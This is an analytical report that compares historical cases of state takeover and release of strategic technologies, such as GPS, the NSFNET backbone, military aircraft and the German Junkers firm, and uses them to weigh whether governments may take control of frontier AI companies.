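# Factors that predict state takeover across historical strategic technologies

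## What counts as takeover and release, and the six variables compared

Governments own or run some of the technologies on which national power depends, and leave others to private companies. The US military built the Global Positioning System and still operates it. Private companies invented the integrated circuit and still make most of the world's chips, even though nearly every modern weapon needs them. Other technologies have moved between private and state control, some more than once. The US Navy took over the country's private radio stations in 1917 and gave them back after the First World War. The British Post Office bought out the telegraph companies in 1870, and the state kept the network for more than a century.

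Why states keep or take some technologies and leave others alone is mostly a question for historians, but it has a practical side. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump told TIME that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A fair test of what predicts state takeover needs to include technologies in which the state was not involved as well as those in which it was. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that AI is coming under government authority like every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military applications) that has altered the balance of state power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a milder claim, contrasting the private development of AI with the state's role in nuclear weapons, space exploration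 and telecommunications. Both use examples in which the state was involved. A fair test also needs a fixed definition of "government authority", since a loose one would cover any technology subject to safety inspections.

In this report, a strategic technology is one whose control noticeably changes a state's military or economic power. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) define the term more strictly. They treat an asset's strategic level as the product of three factors: its importance, its externalities (costs and benefits that individual firms or military services ignore because they fall on someone else), and the degree to which those externalities are rivalrous between nations. They call the last factor "nationalization", but the term does not refer to state ownership. By their definition, many military goods are not strategic. Machine guns matter in war, for example,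 but a state can buy them on the world market or make them in its existing factories, so its leaders need not worry about them. The theory identifies the technologies that deserve a government's attention but leaves open whether the government should own any of them.

### Degrees of control

In the strict sense, nationalization is the transfer of a private firm or its assets into state ownership. States also have many weaker instruments. Everyday usage is little help here because it is so loose. During the banking crisis, Elliott (2009) complained in *Bank Nationalization* that the word meant different things to different people, but himself described a 30 to 40 percent government stake in Citigroup as partial nationalization. A short history on the site Bunk counts the railroads in 1917, gold and silver under the New Deal, and the carmakers of the 2000s all as American nationalizations.

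Regulation is the weakest form of state control. The state forbids some uses or customers, and the owner decides everything else. A contract gives the state more control because the state pays for the work and writes the specification, but the company keeps its shareholders and engineers and can decline to bid. That freedom can be limited, because a company that depends on one customer will usually do what that customer wants, even though it remains private. Lockheed Martin, for example, received $61.4 billion in US defense contracts in fiscal year 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service overview of the defense industry.

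Washington has lately made heavy use of financial arrangements that fall between contract and ownership. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists loans to mining companies, long-term partnerships, a share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue in return for export permission, and an $8.9 billion equity investment in the chipmaker Intel. The Intel stake gives the government little control. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* puts it at 9.9 percent, with no board seat and an agreement to vote with the board on most matters. Even at MP Materials, a rare-earth producer in which the Defense Department is the largest shareholder, the government owns only 15 percent. A "golden share" can give the government more influence than its small monetary value suggests, because it carries special rights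 such as a veto over major corporate decisions. The government received one when it approved the sale of U.S. Steel to a Japanese buyer.

The next form is the plant that the government owns and a private contractor runs. In the United States, the government-owned Defense Plant Corporation built about 2,300 factories during the Second World War, according to *Public Factories* (Dodge and Sitaraman 2026). The corporation paid for each plant, kept the title, and leased the plant to a company, usually for a nominal rent. The company managed the daily work and, according to the journal American Affairs, had an option to buy the plant after the war. In March 1977, contractors still operated 80 of the Defense Department's 131 industrial facilities, according to GAO's *Maintaining Excess Capacity in DOD Industrial Reserve Facilities Costs the Government Millions* (1978).

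In the most complete form of takeover, the state owns the whole enterprise or the law reserves the field to it. A Senate committee under Gerald Nye proposed this for American munitions in the 1930s, and 82 percent of respondents to a 1936 Gallup poll wanted to ban making munitions for private profit. Dodge and Sitaraman write that Congress declined largely because military leaders preferred to buy from a mix of public and private producers.

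A takeover occurs when the state gains ownership of a privately held technology, gains the power to decide its development and use, or closes the field to private firms. Regulation, contracts and minority stakes don't count as takeover. Neither does a golden share, unless its veto is broad enough to determine what the company develops and who may use it. A bill now before the Senate would count, because it would make certain AI companies transfer half of their equity to a government fund, along with votes and board seats.

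The definition of takeover includes closing the field to others because a state can get the same result that way. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes how a government project that monopolized the necessary computing power could amount to a ban on advanced AI training anywhere else, without nationalizing any company. Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) also treats control as separable from ownership. Its title is the usual name for growing state control over private firms without full ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls formal seizure only the outer edge of a continuum.

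Government-owned plants are hard to classify because a government can own a factory without controlling the technology. In 1916 Congress authorized a public armor-plate works after an investigation showed that steel companies had been overcharging the Navy. This was not a takeover, since the Navy gained a supplier and a bargaining chip but the private mills stayed in business. The government took over synthetic rubber when it built more than fifty plants, had the companies share their patents, and decided how much rubber the country would make. Wartime aircraft production falls in between. Dodge and Sitaraman report that the federal government came to own most of the capacity in that industry too, but the aircraft companies kept their designs and design teams, so this report counts the case as private. A stricter reader could reasonably count it as a takeover for the years 1941 to 1945.

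Release, the opposite of takeover, means that the state leaves a technology in private hands or gives up control it had. Public access alone does not count as release. Anyone can receive GPS signals for free, but the US military still decides what the satellites transmit.

### Four histories, and why a state-led project is not a takeover

Technologies fall into four groups, depending on who originated them and whether the state ended up controlling them. The US government originated both GPS and the Internet backbone, but kept GPS and released the backbone. Private inventors originated both the British telegraph and integrated circuits; the British state took over the telegraph from its owners, while integrated circuits stayed with their makers.

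Only the history of the telegraph companies involves a takeover. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is the most famous precedent for state power over technology, but it was a state-led project. In such a project, the state decides on development and acquires the result, whoever does the work. Private firms did much of the work on the bomb under contract, but none had a working bomb for the Army to seize.

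The distinction matters a great deal in forecasts about AI. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 study, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to estimate the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming such a system first appears in the United States by 2035. The outcome counts only if the government decides whether and when development starts and stops, and also acquires the system and so decides on its use. It would not count if a president got daily reports on a company's work and could halt it but left the finished system with the company, or if a law merely obliged a company to hand over a copy afterward.

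The participants' average answer was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent confidence interval running from 11 to 61. A reader in a hurry could take that for the probability of nationalization. The study's own breakdown is quite different:

| Form of the government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor, working by agreement | 9% |
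| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization of a company's project midway | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

The last two rows are takeovers as defined above, and they make up 7 of the 34 points. The true share could be somewhat larger, since the study's consortium may include a nationalized laboratory. Reading the headline figure as a forecast of seizure therefore overstates the participants' expectation by a factor of up to five. Making the same mistake with historical cases would mean counting every large government program as evidence that governments take things from companies.

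### The coding rules

Six variables might explain which technologies end up under state control: who originated the technology, how obvious its military value was, whether it emerged in wartime, how much capital it needed, how much secrecy it needed, and how large its civilian market was. Each variable has a yes-or-no value. Finer scales would capture more information, but with only thirteen cases, a five-point scale would leave most grades nearly empty.

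The answers describe each technology at the date of its first working version, meaning the first device or system that did its job at all, however badly. Using this early date limits hindsight. Once a ministry has taken over an industry, its files fill up with memoranda on how vital the industry is, and a historian who knows the outcome will find military importance wherever he looks. A technology's strategic importance also changes over time. Ding and Dafoe treat integrated circuits as strategic from 1980, more than two decades after the first one worked, and nitrates as strategic from 1914 to 1918, when a British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean supplies it needed for explosives.

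| Variable | Yes if, at the date of the first working version, |
|---|---|
| State origin | the version came out of a state-led project; a research grant that leaves the result with the researchers does not count |
| Military salience | an armed service was already buying the technology, paying for its development or asking for it in writing |
| Wartime birth | the country was fighting a war for which its government had mobilized the economy |
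| Capital intensity | bringing the technology into full use would cost more than 0.1 percent of a year's GDP, on the estimates of the time |
| Need for secrecy | publication of the working details would give a hostile state a military capability, or cost the home state a source of intelligence |
| Civilian market | private customers were buying the technology, or an older product it could replace, in quantities that could keep a company alive without state orders |

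The war variable records whether a technology originated during a war. It excludes the Cold War, which would otherwise mark every case after the late 1940s as wartime and make the variable useless. The date of a takeover doesn't affect it. Radio originated in peacetime and was taken over during a war, so it counts as a peacetime case, and its seizure belongs in the record of what the state did.

The capital threshold comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which used it to identify megaprojects. It is a crude proxy for the sum that private investors could raise, because investors in 2026 can raise far more than investors in 1940 could. An official secrecy order is not evidence that a technology needed secrecy. Such an order is already a step toward state control, so counting it would treat part of the outcome as a cause.

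This report records state control at its peak and again ten years after the state first took or held the technology. Judged by the peak alone, American radio would look as thoroughly state-run as the British telegraph. The later measurement separates temporary wartime control from a lasting change of ownership. Any fixed interval will mislead in some cases. The US government sold its synthetic rubber plants in 1955, shortly after the ten-year mark, so this measure still counts them as state-owned.

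### The thirteen cases

All thirteen are American or British, so their records are easier to compare. The results are harder to apply to a country like China for the same reason.

- Satellite navigation: the US military built GPS and kept it. European governments later paid for a system of their own, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, a precedent that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) urges on the states that now lead in AI.
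- The Internet backbone: the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, opened a national trunk network in 1986 and left the traffic to commercial carriers in 1995.
- Military aircraft: the Wright brothers flew in 1903 on their own money, and private companies still build America's warplanes.
- US radio: after the Navy returned the stations, it helped bring about the patent pool that, in the account CSIS gives, made the Radio Corporation of America possible.
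- The British jet engine: Frank Whittle's small company, Power Jets, ran its first engine in 1937, and the government nationalized the company in 1944.
- US synthetic rubber: private companies had the chemistry, and the state built the industry after Japan cut off the natural supply in 1942.
- Communications satellites: AT&T paid for Telstar, which went up in July 1962, and within weeks Congress had assigned international satellite traffic to a new chartered company, Comsat.
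- Nuclear fission: the first reactor ran in 1942 under the Army's bomb project, and Congress made fissile material a state monopoly in 1946.
- Private gas centrifuges: in the 1960s a few American companies worked at their own expense on machines that enrich uranium, until the Atomic Energy Commission stopped them.
- Public-key cryptography: university researchers published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, over the objections of people in US intelligence. British government cryptographers had found it several years earlier and told nobody.
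- Integrated circuits: Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed them privately around 1960 and sold much of the early output to missile and space programs.
- The British telegraph: private companies built the network from the late 1830s and ran it for three decades before the Post Office bought them out.
- Recombinant DNA: university biologists first joined genes from different organisms in the early 1970s, and the US government wrote safety rules for the laboratories it funded and left the industry to private firms.

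## Origin: whether the state or private firms built it first

Whoever builds a technology controls it at first. A government that runs the project ends up with the patents, the plant and a staff of engineers, and it can keep control by doing nothing. To take control of a technology that a private company built, the United States government needs a legal power to do so. It also needs money, because the Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property without just compensation. Even then, it may get less than it paid for, because the people who know how the technology works can resign after the government buys their laboratories.

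State origin should make lasting state control more likely, mostly through inertia. If a technology began in state hands, the government already controls it, and the question is whether it gives up control. Private origin makes state control harder but not impossible. Private inventors developed both radio and the jet engine, and the American and British governments still took them over.

### Leung's life-cycle model

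A starting advantage may also fade. Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), gives the most developed account of how that happens. The thesis covers strategic general-purpose technologies, which have many uses and could bring vast economic value and substantially affect national security. Leung argues that the politics around such a technology follow a fairly predictable course.

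Her model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms want profit. Researchers, by which she means scientists in universities and nonprofit institutes, want to pursue their research. These goals stay the same, but four things change: who has the research money, who can advance the technology, how far the law restricts everyone else, and how worried the public is.

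In the first phase, "emergence and promise", the returns are too uncertain for private investors. The government pays for most of the research, which universities and government laboratories carry out. The second phase, "commercialisation and proliferation", begins once the economic value is clear enough to attract private capital. Start-ups appear, costs fall, other countries build their own capability, and armed forces try to fit commercial products into their equipment. By the third phase, "consolidation and contestation", a few large firms dominate the market and their relations with the state worsen. An accident or misuse often triggers this phase by frightening the public and giving officials the support they need for new rules.

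Over the whole cycle, research money and inventive capacity move from the state to firms, leaving the state with the power to make law. Officials come to depend on companies for the best technology while trying to stop them from spreading it abroad, typically through export controls. Nationalization is not a regular part of the cycle. If Leung is right, it is normal for these technologies to start with the state, and that origin does little to predict who will control them thirty years later.

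She tests the model on three American cases and then applies it to AI, with these dates:

| Technology | Emergence | Commercialisation | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | from 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | from 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | 1991–2000, then from 2001 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | from 2013 | not reached by 2019 |

Leung concludes that the model describes much of this history accurately. Aerospace fits at the start, when the state was in charge. NASA began work in 1958 with 8,000 employees and three major laboratories from its predecessor. However, researchers had less influence in aerospace than the state or firms did. To fit cryptography, the model needs a third phase in two parts, and the timing also differs. Leung expects conflict between the state and researchers to grow as a technology matures, but people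 in US intelligence were already objecting to the publication of public-key cryptography in the 1970s. The timing is also a problem for biotechnology, because the federal government issued safety rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976, when the industry hardly existed.

The model's overall fit deserves limited weight for two reasons. Leung drew the model from existing literature and what she calls general intuition, then refined it using the same cases, so they are not an independent test. All three technologies also developed large commercial markets, as her definition more or less requires, so the model is a poor guide to when a government will keep what it built. Satellite navigation and the Internet backbone are more useful for that question, because the US government originated both and kept only satellite navigation.

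### Satellite navigation

In April 1973, William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered a joint program office under Air Force leadership to develop a precision navigation system. The office combined a Navy project with an Air Force one to create GPS. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit, and a receiver that picks up at least four satellites can work out where it is. Because the signal travels only one way, an extra user costs the operator nothing, so the Pentagon could give the signal away while keeping the satellites.

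The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* traces the idea to the start of the program. In a 1973 memo, Clements told the designers to consider civil users, and the management plan of July 1974 provided an unencrypted signal for them. The Defense Department announced a policy of civil access in 1981. President Reagan is nevertheless popularly credited with opening GPS to civilians after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 on September 1, 1983, killing all 269 people on board. In a statement of September 16, the White House (1983) did offer GPS to civilian aircraft once the system became operational, which it expected to happen in 1988. But Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, finds no record of any directive that changed the program as a result.

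The 1983 promise gave away very little, but Weeden writes that it mattered later because officials kept citing it in arguments between departments over how good the civil signal should be. The military added a random error to the public signal, a practice called Selective Availability, so that enemies could not use GPS at full precision. Civil users found ways to correct the error. The Department of Transportation then set up its own correction service for aircraft, broadcast from satellites over the United States, so one federal department was paying to correct an error that another had added.

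President Clinton's first national GPS policy, in March 1996, promised to end the degradation of civil GPS signals within ten years and set up a board chaired jointly by Defense and Transportation. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton 2000) announced on May 1, 2000, almost six years ahead of that deadline, that the degradation would stop at midnight, making civil receivers up to ten times more accurate. The government's own page on *Selective Availability* puts the change a few minutes after midnight Eastern time, which was May 2. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

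The Defense Department still kept much of its control over GPS. By 2000 it had shown that it could deny GPS signals within a chosen region, and it had concluded from threat assessments that ending the worldwide error would have minimal impact on national security. It kept the encrypted military signals and still operated the satellites. Civil agencies complained for years afterward that it also kept complete control of the budget.

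Opening the GPS signal to civilians brought the United States large economic gains, most of which went to users and equipment makers. *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), a White House fact sheet, counted more than 4 million users and a market of $8 billion. A 2019 study cited by Weeden estimated, as a rough order of magnitude, that the benefits to the US economy through 2017 exceeded $1.4 trillion. Some defense officials wanted to recover part of the program's cost through user fees, but the proposal failed, largely because fees would have discouraged use and given other countries a reason to build competing systems.

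Keeping competitors away was an aim in itself. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Global Positioning System* that if the United States became an unreliable steward, it would risk losing the economic and diplomatic benefits of its investment. According to Weeden, security officials also hoped that if GPS became the world's standard, other governments might not build their own systems, and everyone would depend on one that the US military controlled.

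This part of the plan failed. The United States had blocked European participation in GPS, and the European Union started its own system, Galileo, in 1999. American efforts to dissuade the Europeans strengthened their support for Galileo. At one point the Europeans planned to put a protected Galileo signal on the same frequencies as a new American military signal, so that the US military could not jam Galileo without jamming its own signal. A 2004 agreement moved the European signal. Free access had made GPS popular, but it could not satisfy governments that wanted control over the system, which the Pentagon had never offered.

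### The Internet backbone

The Internet also began with defense money. In 1969, the Defense Department's research agency started ARPANET, an experimental network linking distant computers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) later took over responsibility for the American research network and built NSFNET. Its backbone first connected six supercomputer centers and later regional networks too. Published accounts differ on whether it opened in 1985 or 1986.

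NSFNET was a state-led project, but the state owned and ran little of it. From 1987 Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, managed the backbone under an agreement with NSF, while IBM supplied the computers and the telephone company MCI supplied the lines. Kahin (1990), in *Commercialization of the Internet summary report*, observed that private companies already owned the physical circuits and that the private sector usually ran the networks on top of them. NSF had the budget and the right to set conditions, one of which barred commercial traffic from the backbone.

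That rule became hard to defend as the network grew. In 1989 traffic was doubling every seven months, and commercial networks were appearing all over the country. In 1990 the NSFNET partners created a company, Advanced Network Services (ANS), to provide the backbone service. ANS then set up a commercial subsidiary. According to a Belfer Center paper, rival networks accused ANS in 1991 of using its government contract to gain an unfair advantage.

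NSF did not much want to keep running a network. Stephen Wolff, who ran its networking division, saw the agency's role as creating the initial demand for a commercial industry. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), he thought it improper for a government body to compete with viable companies. In the project's final report, Frazer's *NSFNET*, Wolff also argues that an agency with limited money cannot start new things unless it stops doing old ones, and that it has no reason to support a commodity. Some in Congress agreed. Kahin quotes a 1990 Senate bill under which a planned national research network would "be phased out when commercial networks can meet the networking needs" of researchers.

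Withdrawing still took NSF years of work. It published a draft plan in 1992, received more than 240 pages of comments, and issued the final version in the spring of 1993. NSF paid for exchange points where commercial carriers could pass traffic to one another, and for a shared registry of routes. It also gave the regional networks money to buy service from those carriers, phased out over four years. MCI won the contract to run a separate high-speed network for the supercomputer centers.

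NSF wanted the regional networks off the old backbone by October 31, 1994, but none met the deadline, according to Harris and Gerich's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (1996). One missed it by a day and others by three or four months. Merit had to send irrevocable 60-day termination notices to keep the process moving. The backbone closed at midnight on April 30, 1995, which the National Science Foundation's *NSFNET Backbone Decommissioned* (1995) confirms. By then it connected more than 50,000 networks, up from 217 in July 1988.

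The government got the commercial industry Wolff had wanted to carry the traffic, and research money for faster networks, but it was less successful at getting a competitive industry. Kesan and Shah (2001), in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, assume that privatization was right and criticize how NSF did it. They argue that NSF favored its existing contractors and made important decisions without public input, and that a few large carriers could then keep newcomers out. They found the same faults in the government's handling of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. The contractor for that system sold for $3.9 million in 1995 and, with a government-granted monopoly, reached a market value of $21 billion.

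Both GPS and the NSF backbone came out of state-led projects, so origin can't explain why the United States kept one and released the other. It does explain why releasing the backbone took more effort than keeping GPS. The Pentagon could keep GPS without a new law or compensation to an owner, whereas NSF needed about three years to get out of a network it no longer wanted. State origin gives a government lasting control only if the project leaves it with something that others cannot easily replace. The Defense Department had a working satellite system that its own forces used. NSF had a set of agreements with organizations that already owned the equipment and knew how to run it, and other companies were selling much the same service.

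### Scoring AI

Early AI research received a lot of public money. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, traces the field to the 1950s and to pioneering work by Alan Turing and the RAND Corporation, among others. RAND, a nonprofit, was then funded largely by Air Force contracts. Leung's first phase for AI, in which she expects government to be the main funder, lasts until 2012.

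The AI systems that governments now worry about have a different origin. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that a small number of firms in the United States and China produce the most capable models. The American firms are private and developed their models themselves. If the technology being scored is the general-purpose model of the past few years, the state clearly did not build it first.

Dating AI from the first idea weakens the case against state origin, but probably doesn't change the answer. Most public support for AI was research funding that left the results with the researchers, which does not count as state origin. RAND's early programs are the best candidates for an exception because the Air Force paid for them, though it did not gain control of the field. A looser rule that counted any public funding would classify AI as state-originated. It would do the same for recombinant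 DNA, which came out of university laboratories with federal research money, and the variable would then no longer measure what a government possesses.

As of 2026, the US government has paid for a good part of the science behind AI, but it does not own the leading companies' model weights (the numbers produced in training that determine what a model can do) or employ the people who trained the models. To take over one of these companies, it would need legal authority and a very large sum of money, and it would still have to persuade the staff to stay.

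Private origin makes frontier AI expensive for a government to own, but restricting the firms that build it costs far less. In June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. This was regulation rather than a takeover, since Anthropic kept its models and researchers. Leung predicted something close to this in 2019, when she wrote that the state would increasingly constrain AI firms by law, particularly through export controls. Officials who can get the control they want from a licensing rule may see no need to own frontier AI.

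## Military salience: why importance to the armed forces is not enough

Military need gives a state a reason to take over a supplier, but it is not enough on its own to predict takeover. Licensing rules may give officials enough control over most technologies, but they may not be enough for those that armed forces need in order to fight. A private supplier could refuse a military order or go bankrupt before completing it, whereas a state that owns the supplier can give it orders and cover its losses.

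Aviation history gives this view some support. Byers (2002), in *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany*, writes that in the first half of the twentieth century states went from buying from aircraft makers to supervising them and then owning many of them. He argues that this was justified from the state's point of view because modern war required huge numbers of aircraft at short notice, and civilian customers bought too few to keep the makers in business. A state that badly needs a product and is nearly its only buyer suffers most when the maker fails.

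Grogan makes the broadest version of the claim. He writes that every dual-use technology that materially changes state power has come under government authority "in national security applications," a qualifier that narrows the claim considerably. His examples include the Internet, where the US government runs two classified networks, SIPRNET and JWICS, and leaves the public network to commercial companies. Private companies launch rockets under government licenses. Washington classified cryptography as a munition and demanded access to the keys, but the technology still spread beyond its control. Nuclear weapons are his only example of a field that the state closed to private firms. Grogan says that the government's authority is over strategic applications, "not ownership of the underlying physics or mathematics."

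Put that way, the claim is hard to dispute, but it predicts very little about takeover, because every government decides what its own armed forces use. Grogan also argues that the US government "constitutes" the market for classified AI work, because it decides which vendors may enter. That gives officials great power over companies that want military business, but much less over what those companies build for everyone else. In this report's terms, nearly all of his examples are regulation or procurement.

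### What a state can get by contract

A state that is the main buyer of a technology can usually get what it needs without owning the maker. It can write the specification, pay for the development, inspect the work and forbid exports. The company supplies the engineers and management, and has a profit motive to keep costs down. The state can reduce the risk that the company will refuse to cooperate by keeping a second supplier or buying the designs along with the product. Grogan makes a similar point about open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A government that holds a copy does not depend on the developer's policies or finances, because the developer cannot take the copy back.

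Nazi Germany is a demanding test of this argument, since few governments have had more power to seize companies or a more urgent military program. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, found that the regime generally respected freedom of contract, even for war-related projects. Officials let companies choose among several kinds of contract, partly because they believed private owners had better incentives to become more efficient. In this account, companies still had ample room to decide what to produce and where to invest, despite rationing and licensing.

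In *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, the historian Peter Hayes (2008) thinks this account leaves out fear. He agrees that the regime preferred inducements, and that it seized companies or set up state-owned competitors only in highly important cases where inducements had failed. But he argues that a few spectacular cases intimidated everyone else. In 1934 the government conscripted private companies to finance a synthetic fuel producer. In 1937 it all but confiscated iron ore fields belonging to the steel companies, after Hermann Göring warned their leaders that he would use the laws against economic sabotage on anyone who resisted. Such threats continued for years. In 1939 the American managers of the carmaker Opel agreed to make parts for German bombers to avoid a takeover by Junkers, an aircraft company the regime had seized.

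Hayes writes that most executives feared losing markets and specialized knowledge to state-backed competitors more than they feared nationalization. When the chemical company IG Farben was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibers, five new regional producers appeared with largely public financing.

The two sides agree that takeovers were rare, even though nearly all of heavy industry mattered to rearmament, but they disagree about why companies signed the contracts. If Hayes is right, a state can have a great deal of control over industry while taking over few companies. His evidence from company records is strong for the largest firms. The rarity of takeovers is still evidence against the idea that a state takes ownership of whatever its armed forces need.

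### Military aircraft in four countries

Comparing one technology across several countries is a better test, because the technology's military value is then roughly the same everywhere. Military aircraft are well suited to it. By the late 1930s the United States, Britain, France and Germany all regarded them as vital, yet the ownership of the companies that built them differed widely:

| Country | Main airframe makers in 1939 |
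|---|---|
| United States | Private |
| Britain | Private, with some government-owned factories under company management |
| Germany | Mostly private, but the state owned Junkers and Arado |
| France | Mostly state-controlled, in six regional companies |

France and Germany are not among this report's thirteen cases, so they can also be used to check results that come only from the United States and Britain.

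#### The United States

The U.S. Army wanted aircraft before anyone had built a working one. In 1898 the War Department gave the astronomer Samuel Langley $50,000 to build a flying machine, which crashed into the Potomac twice in the autumn of 1903. The Wright brothers flew that December without government money. The coding rules count aircraft as militarily salient from their invention because the Army had already paid for Langley's attempt. Yet the Army turned the Wrights down in 1905 and ordered its first airplane from them only in 1908.

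The Army and Navy later became the industry's most important customers, but the design companies stayed private even during the Second World War. The Cold War then kept military demand high, and private contractors took work from the government's own arsenals and shipyards.

The political scientist Aaron Friedberg attributes this outcome to American anti-statism, a distrust of central power rooted in the country's political institutions and ideas. In his 2000 book *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, he argues that this distrust limited how far the government could tax, conscript and direct industry during the Cold War, so officials bought weapons from private companies. Friedberg thinks this helped the United States in the long run, because the Soviet Union's more centralized system wore out its economy. His argument fits the aircraft industry well, but contracting also gave the Air Force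 good aircraft, so it is hard to separate the influence of anti-statism from the government's satisfaction with what it bought.

#### Germany

Hugo Junkers began building the world's first all-metal aircraft in 1915 and spent much of the next two decades resisting officials who wanted to direct his work. According to Byers, state agencies took control of his companies three times between 1916 and 1933, and he got them back twice.

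The last of these struggles began in September 1931, when Junkers pledged shares in his aircraft company to the Transport Ministry in exchange for more time to pay his engine company's debts. The pledge in effect made the ministry the majority shareholder. In March 1932 Junkers declared that he could not pay his debts. The ministry suspended its payments and subsidies, and work at the aircraft factory stopped in May. A committee of creditors ordered the creation of a new operating company with managers independent of Junkers. He kept ownership of the aircraft and engine businesses that November only by selling the older company that had financed his research.

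The ministry also wanted Junkers's patents. Germany was rearming in secret, and military planners had calculated that the country's aircraft factories could build at most a hundred planes a month. With existing reserves, that would keep an air force fighting for about six weeks. The planners wanted a state-controlled pool of patents so that other manufacturers could build the best designs under license. Junkers refused to give up his patents without what he considered fair payment.

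After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, officials could use the police. Erhard Milch, a former Junkers employee and now state secretary for aviation, demanded Junkers's patents in March. Police arrested three of Junkers's associates, and a prosecutor extended his treason investigation to Junkers's son. Junkers signed the patents over on June 2. On October 17, police arrested Junkers himself, then 74, in Bavaria and drove him to Dessau, where his factories were. The prosecutor and the head of the local chamber of commerce told him that criminal proceedings would begin in the morning unless he gave up 51 percent of his shares. He agreed at 2 a.m., after six hours.

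By then the ministry already had the technology through the patents, and it wanted the shares in order to change the management. Many of its officials remembered the failure of an earlier Junkers factory in Russia and doubted that the company could switch from skilled workshop methods to mass production. Milch's choice for chairman, Heinrich Koppenberg, had no aviation experience but had reorganized a steel company around assembly lines.

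Junkers still owned a minority of the shares and continued to fight. In the summer of 1934, Germany's supreme court refused to hear the treason case for lack of evidence. The Air Ministry then had the aviation law changed so that aircraft makers needed its permission to operate and the state could take over private firms for "reasonable compensation." Junkers died in February 1935, before the two sides agreed on a price for his remaining assets. By 1938 the state-owned company employed more than 45,000 people.

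Byers presents the Junkers case as typical of what happened to private initiative in high-technology industries during the twentieth century. It was not unique. In 1936 the Air Ministry had Heinrich Lübbe, the owner of the aircraft maker Arado, arrested and forced him to sell the company to the state. Hayes notes that Ernst Heinkel and Willy Messerschmitt lost their posts at the head of their own firms during the war. But most of the large makers stayed in private ownership, and Junkers's debts had given officials an opportunity to take over his firm. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted German aircraft makers until 1926, and Junkers had spent more on research than he could afford. The new regime gave private industry a large role in its aircraft program and even looked for private buyers for Junkers's firm. The trustee whom Göring appointed recommended a complete takeover because he thought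 nobody would buy a majority of the shares while Hugo Junkers held the rest.

#### France

The French state took over most of the country's aircraft makers by legislation. In May 1936 aircraft workers occupied their factories and set off the largest strike wave of the Third Republic (Chapman, *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry*, 1990). The Popular Front, an alliance of left-wing parties, took office in June, and its cabinet approved a bill to nationalize arms production before the end of the month. *State Control of Arms Industry* (Auckland Star, 1936) reported that the bill was meant to restrict excess profits and would probably cover twelve works, including those of Schneider and Renault. Most of the airframe makers became part of six regional companies under state control.

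Historians disagree about how much ideology drove this. According to a reference article from EBSCO, the main supporters of nationalization in the 1930s were the Socialists, the Communists and the largest trade union federation. Somai's *Changing Role of the State in France* (2019) links the country's first big wave of nationalizations to the Popular Front. Frankenstein's *State interference and rearmament in France 1935-1939* gives more weight to the threat from Hitler. In his view, the state had to become a manufacturer and a banker because France needed to rearm and private companies had plainly failed to do the job.

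The German threat cannot fully explain why France took over its aircraft makers, since Britain faced the same air force and left its own makers in private hands. Frankenstein's point about industrial failure is harder to dismiss. But French companies were struggling just as the left came to power, so the French case alone cannot show whether industrial failure or politics mattered more.

#### Britain

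British aircraft makers such as Hawker and de Havilland remained private throughout rearmament. From 1936 the government paid for additional "shadow" factories and hired companies, many of them carmakers, to run them. The government took over few whole companies during the war. In 1943 it took over Short Brothers, which built heavy bombers, because ministers were dissatisfied with its management.

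The largest British takeovers came in peacetime. A Conservative government nationalized the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971 after it went bankrupt developing a new airliner engine. A Labour government nationalized the main airframe companies in 1977 and merged them into British Aerospace. The next Conservative government began selling the shares in 1981. Military aircraft were as important to Britain in 1981 as in 1977, but a different party was in office.

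### Politics and institutions as a missing variable

None of the six variables in this report records a country's politics, and the aircraft cases suggest that this is a serious gap. Both ideology and the legal means available to officials matter, and the Junkers case shows the importance of legal means particularly well. Weimar officials wanted much the same thing from Junkers as their Nazi successors did, but they had to use his debts to get it. Byers quotes an August 1934 report to Göring complaining that under the "parliamentary state of Weimar" Junkers's connections with all the leading parties had protected him. The head of the Nazi party's paramilitary wing, who wrote the report, had reason to exaggerate the weakness of the old system, but the timing of the arrests, which began within two months of Hitler's appointment, supports his account.

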